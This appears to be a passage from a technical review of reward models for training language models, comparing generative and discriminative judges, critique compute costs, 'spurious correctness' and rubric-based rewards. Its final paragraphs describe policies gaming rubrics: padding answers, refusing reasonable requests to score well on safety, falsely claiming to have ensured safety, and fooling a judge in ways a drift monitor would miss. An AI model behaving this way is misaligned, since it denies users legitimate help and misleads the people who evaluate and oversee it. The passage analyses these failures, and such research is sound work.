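Liu and colleagues collect results from GenRM and ThinkPRM, the generative process reward model by Khalifa and colleagues. In each study, the generative and discriminative models started from the same language model. The figures are percentages of problems solved. Most of the discriminative figures and all of the ThinkPRM figures were read from charts.

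| Study | Policy (release year) | Test and method | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM | Gemma-2B (2024) | Word puzzles, best-of-32 | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| GenRM | Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) | GSM8K, best-of-16 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| GenRM | Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) | MATH500, best-of-32 | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| GenRM | Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) | MMLU, best-of-32 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| ThinkPRM | Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | MATH500, best-of-32 | 80 | 87 |
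| ThinkPRM | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024) | AIME 2024, best-of-8 | 30 | 33 |
| ThinkPRM | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (2024) | MATH500, beam search | 65 | 68 |
| ThinkPRM | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024) | GPQA physics, best-of-32 | 64 | 73 |
| ThinkPRM | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) | LiveCodeBench, best-of-32 | 62 | 66 |

The generative model did better in all nine comparisons, by about five points on average. Some gains are small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise from 30% to 33% means solving one more problem. The policies are also much weaker than current ones. Every test has checkable answers, so the table provides little evidence about chat.

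The advantage is less clear on benchmarks that include chat. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models by their average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a discriminative model, averages 80.6, higher than every earlier generative reward model listed. The better of the two listed RM-R1 models averages 77.7. However, the generative models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so their size may explain their lower scores.

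### The cost of critiques

The comparisons in the table give both kinds of reward model the same number of solutions to choose from, which ignores the computation spent on critiques. Singhi and colleagues measure the total in units of one solution. If the policy writes $S$ solutions, the reward model writes $V$ critiques of each, and a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost is

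$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

Generating 32 solutions and 32 critiques of each, with critiques twice as long as solutions, takes as much compute as generating $32 \times (1 + 2 \times 32) = 2{,}080$ solutions without critiques.

One study compared critiques with a majority vote over final answers on 128 competition problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and a fine-tuned copy served as the generative reward model that critiqued them. With critiques, a quarter as many solutions were enough to match the majority vote. But at equal computation, voting did better on smaller budgets. The generative reward model needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

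Critiques helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. Voting also stopped improving after about 128 solutions, so a developer with a large compute budget has more reason to use critiques. As the budget grew, the best number of solutions still increased faster than the best number of critiques.

These results don't apply to essays or chat replies, which have no final answers to count. For these, the alternative that takes less compute is a discriminative reward model, which the experiment did not include. Critiques also take more compute in training, since writing one critique per response, at twice the response's length, triples the text the system has to generate.

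### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In February 2026, Lai and colleagues reported evidence that a generative reward model's reasons matter even when its verdicts are accurate. They compared RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model acting as a judge. The two were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments (74.7% and 74.1%), on pairs from RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%), and on PPE's human votes (65.1% and 65.2%).

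Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge in training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO and the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but it collapsed with RRM-32B.

They attribute the difference to "spurious correctness", meaning correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and has bullet points, while the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is the bullet points. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but during training a policy could earn the same judge's approval by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

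Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it combined the human reviewers' comments, and for the other two benchmarks, it inferred the explanation from the label. Gemini then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference as the reference. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

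The "fidelity score" is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. It is $0.747 \times (1 - 0.590) \approx 0.31$ for RRM-32B and about 0.44 for Qwen3-14B.

They don't state how many reward models their correlations cover, but the results include seven. These are RRM-32B and six Qwen3 models, which come in two sizes (8 and 14 billion parameters) with three versions of each (no extra training, trained on verdicts alone, and trained on verdicts and reasons together). The first two columns below are the published correlations with the policy's average score. The last two are recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

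| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity's large advantage over accuracy as a predictor therefore depends mostly on one failed training run. Without that run, fidelity still predicts better, but six closely related reward models are too few to show that the remaining difference is real. In one exception, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better (59.4 compared with 59.1).

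Gemini's double role is another weakness, because a high fidelity score may partly reflect how closely a reward model's explanations resemble Gemini's. Gemini had the best fidelity score of any model on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. When human annotators repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's HelpSteer3 judgments, Gemini mostly agreed with them (F1 of 0.90), which is reassuring but covers only one reward model and one benchmark. A pair can also have several good explanations, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

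R-Align, the training method the paper is named after, provides better evidence. It rewards a judgment only if the verdict is right and GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper checker than Gemini, finds that the reasons match the reference. The most useful comparison is between the two trained 8-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy differs by less than a point on all three benchmarks. The policy produced with the model trained on verdicts alone averaged 57.6, and the policy produced with the model also trained on reasons averaged 59.7. Accuracy is unlikely to explain this 2.1-point gap, but chance could explain part of it, since the paper reports only one policy for each reward model.

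Later in 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues took a similar approach with STEP-GRM, which writes a list of criteria, gives a verdict on each one, and then names the better response. A separate small model compares the two responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the final verdict, and STEP-GRM is rewarded for agreeing with the small model's judgments. This discourages STEP-GRM from picking a winner first and then rating it better on every criterion. During training, reference rubrics also help STEP-GRM learn which criteria to write.

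On HelpSteer3, training on final verdicts alone raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method raised both, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

Policies trained with DPO on preferences from the larger STEP-GRM model averaged 48.8 across three win rates on chat tests, compared with 40.3 for the starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 47.1 for policies trained with the best alternatives, including a discriminative Skywork model. These results show that STEP-GRM is a useful reward model. They don't show whether the gain came from supervising its reasons, because they don't include a policy trained using the verdict-only version.

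### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also supply the criteria instead of leaving the judge to choose them, and large developers have begun to do so. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), DeepSeek-V4's technical report describes rubric-based training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

A judge scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted average:

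$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $w_k$ is its weight. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has one critical criterion, two major ones and one minor one. A response that meets only the critical criterion gets $5/12 \approx 0.42$, while one that meets all the others gets $7/12 \approx 0.58$. The second response scores higher even though it misses the most important point.

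In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. They also use a program to check criteria where possible. For a criterion such as "gives the correct time", a language model extracts the time from the response and the program compares it with the right answer. The language model never sees the right answer, so it can't copy it by mistake.

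Even when a rubric weights its criteria equally, some can influence the ranking more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score each criterion by the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose a judge gives 10 or −10 on a clear-cut criterion but only 1 or −1 on each of two vaguer ones. A response that meets only the two vague criteria averages −2.7, and one that meets only the clear-cut criterion averages 2.7. Converting the scores to probabilities before averaging brings the averages closer, to 0.49 and 0.51, but leaves the order unchanged. Counting the criteria each response meets would rank the first response higher, but this method also produces many ties.

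Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same average gap between passes and fails lowered the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores, much as GRPO does when a group's rewards are nearly equal. The paper's method instead limits how much any one criterion can separate two responses. It gave the best rankings of the methods compared and, as a reward for GRPO, the best score on a writing test.

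### Who writes the criteria

Experts write good rubrics, but writing them is slow and expensive, so many developers use language models instead. Shan and Shao describe several approaches. Some developers apply a fixed set of principles to every prompt, while others generate a separate checklist for each prompt or derive criteria by comparing good responses with bad ones. Some systems also revise the criteria as the policy improves.

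Tkachenko and colleagues start with five draft rubrics for each prompt. They keep the one that best separates a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's, then look for gaps in it. For example, one language model writes deliberately bad responses, another lists their defects, and they add a criterion for any defect the rubric missed. Finally, they remove criteria that the weaker model clearly meets more often than the stronger one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Comparing strong and weak models needs no human labels, but it could favour criteria that reflect the stronger model's style instead of its quality. Early reward model benchmarks had the same problem.

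In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse generated rubrics are than human ones. Their benchmark has 1,147 response pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. They chose pairs with complex instructions, faulty reasoning, or a rejected response that looks better because it is longer, neater or more confident. For each prompt, experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. Each judge then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it generated, and with the human rubric.

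| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human rubrics raised accuracy by about 26 points more than the judges' own rubrics did. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter model scored 44.6%, worse than guessing. Scores can fall this low because the benchmark favours pairs with a misleading appearance, so these scores don't measure how often a judge would be wrong on ordinary requests.

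One prompt asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the calculation, so the judge prefers a response that assumes 3%. Generating more criteria did not solve this kind of problem, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four.

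Judges also made mistakes with human rubrics. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. Making essential criteria binding, as Yu and colleagues do, would prevent that error.

### Rubrics and the trained policy

RubricBench measures accuracy and does not test whether better rubrics train better policies. In the small-judge study, the judge that was most accurate on fixed answers trained the worst policy, so higher accuracy may not lead to better training. Some 2026 studies do train policies. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with their generated rubrics, and it scored 4.5% higher on the medical test HealthBench than when trained with rubrics from the strongest competing method. HealthBench has its own expert-written rubrics, so it is at least partly independent of the training reward.

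Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on three datasets, and on all three, rubric rewards beat a single check of the final answer, by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests. They chose each policy's best checkpoint by its average on those same tests, which probably makes both sets of scores somewhat too high.

Such results don't clearly show which rubric method is best. Shan and Shao call for a standardized benchmark, noting that researchers use different starting models, tests and training settings.

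They also describe three ways a policy can exploit a rubric. It can pad its answers to seem complete. It can sacrifice one criterion for another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety. Or it can repeat the rubric's wording, for example by claiming to have ensured safety without doing so. They present this list as their own synthesis of the literature rather than as an established finding. There is some direct evidence of exploitation, including that the HealthBench policy lost a quarter of its gains when trained with a weak verifier. Yu and colleagues report that fixed checks and hiding information from the judge reduced the number of bad responses that passed.

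Shan and Shao propose detecting changes in how a judge applies a criterion by having it score a fixed set of responses throughout training. They would measure drift as one minus the correlation between the judge's current and original scores. They have not yet tested this method, and it would miss an important kind of exploitation. A policy can learn to write new responses that fool an unchanged judge, and the measured drift would still be zero because the judge's scores on the fixed set would stay the same.
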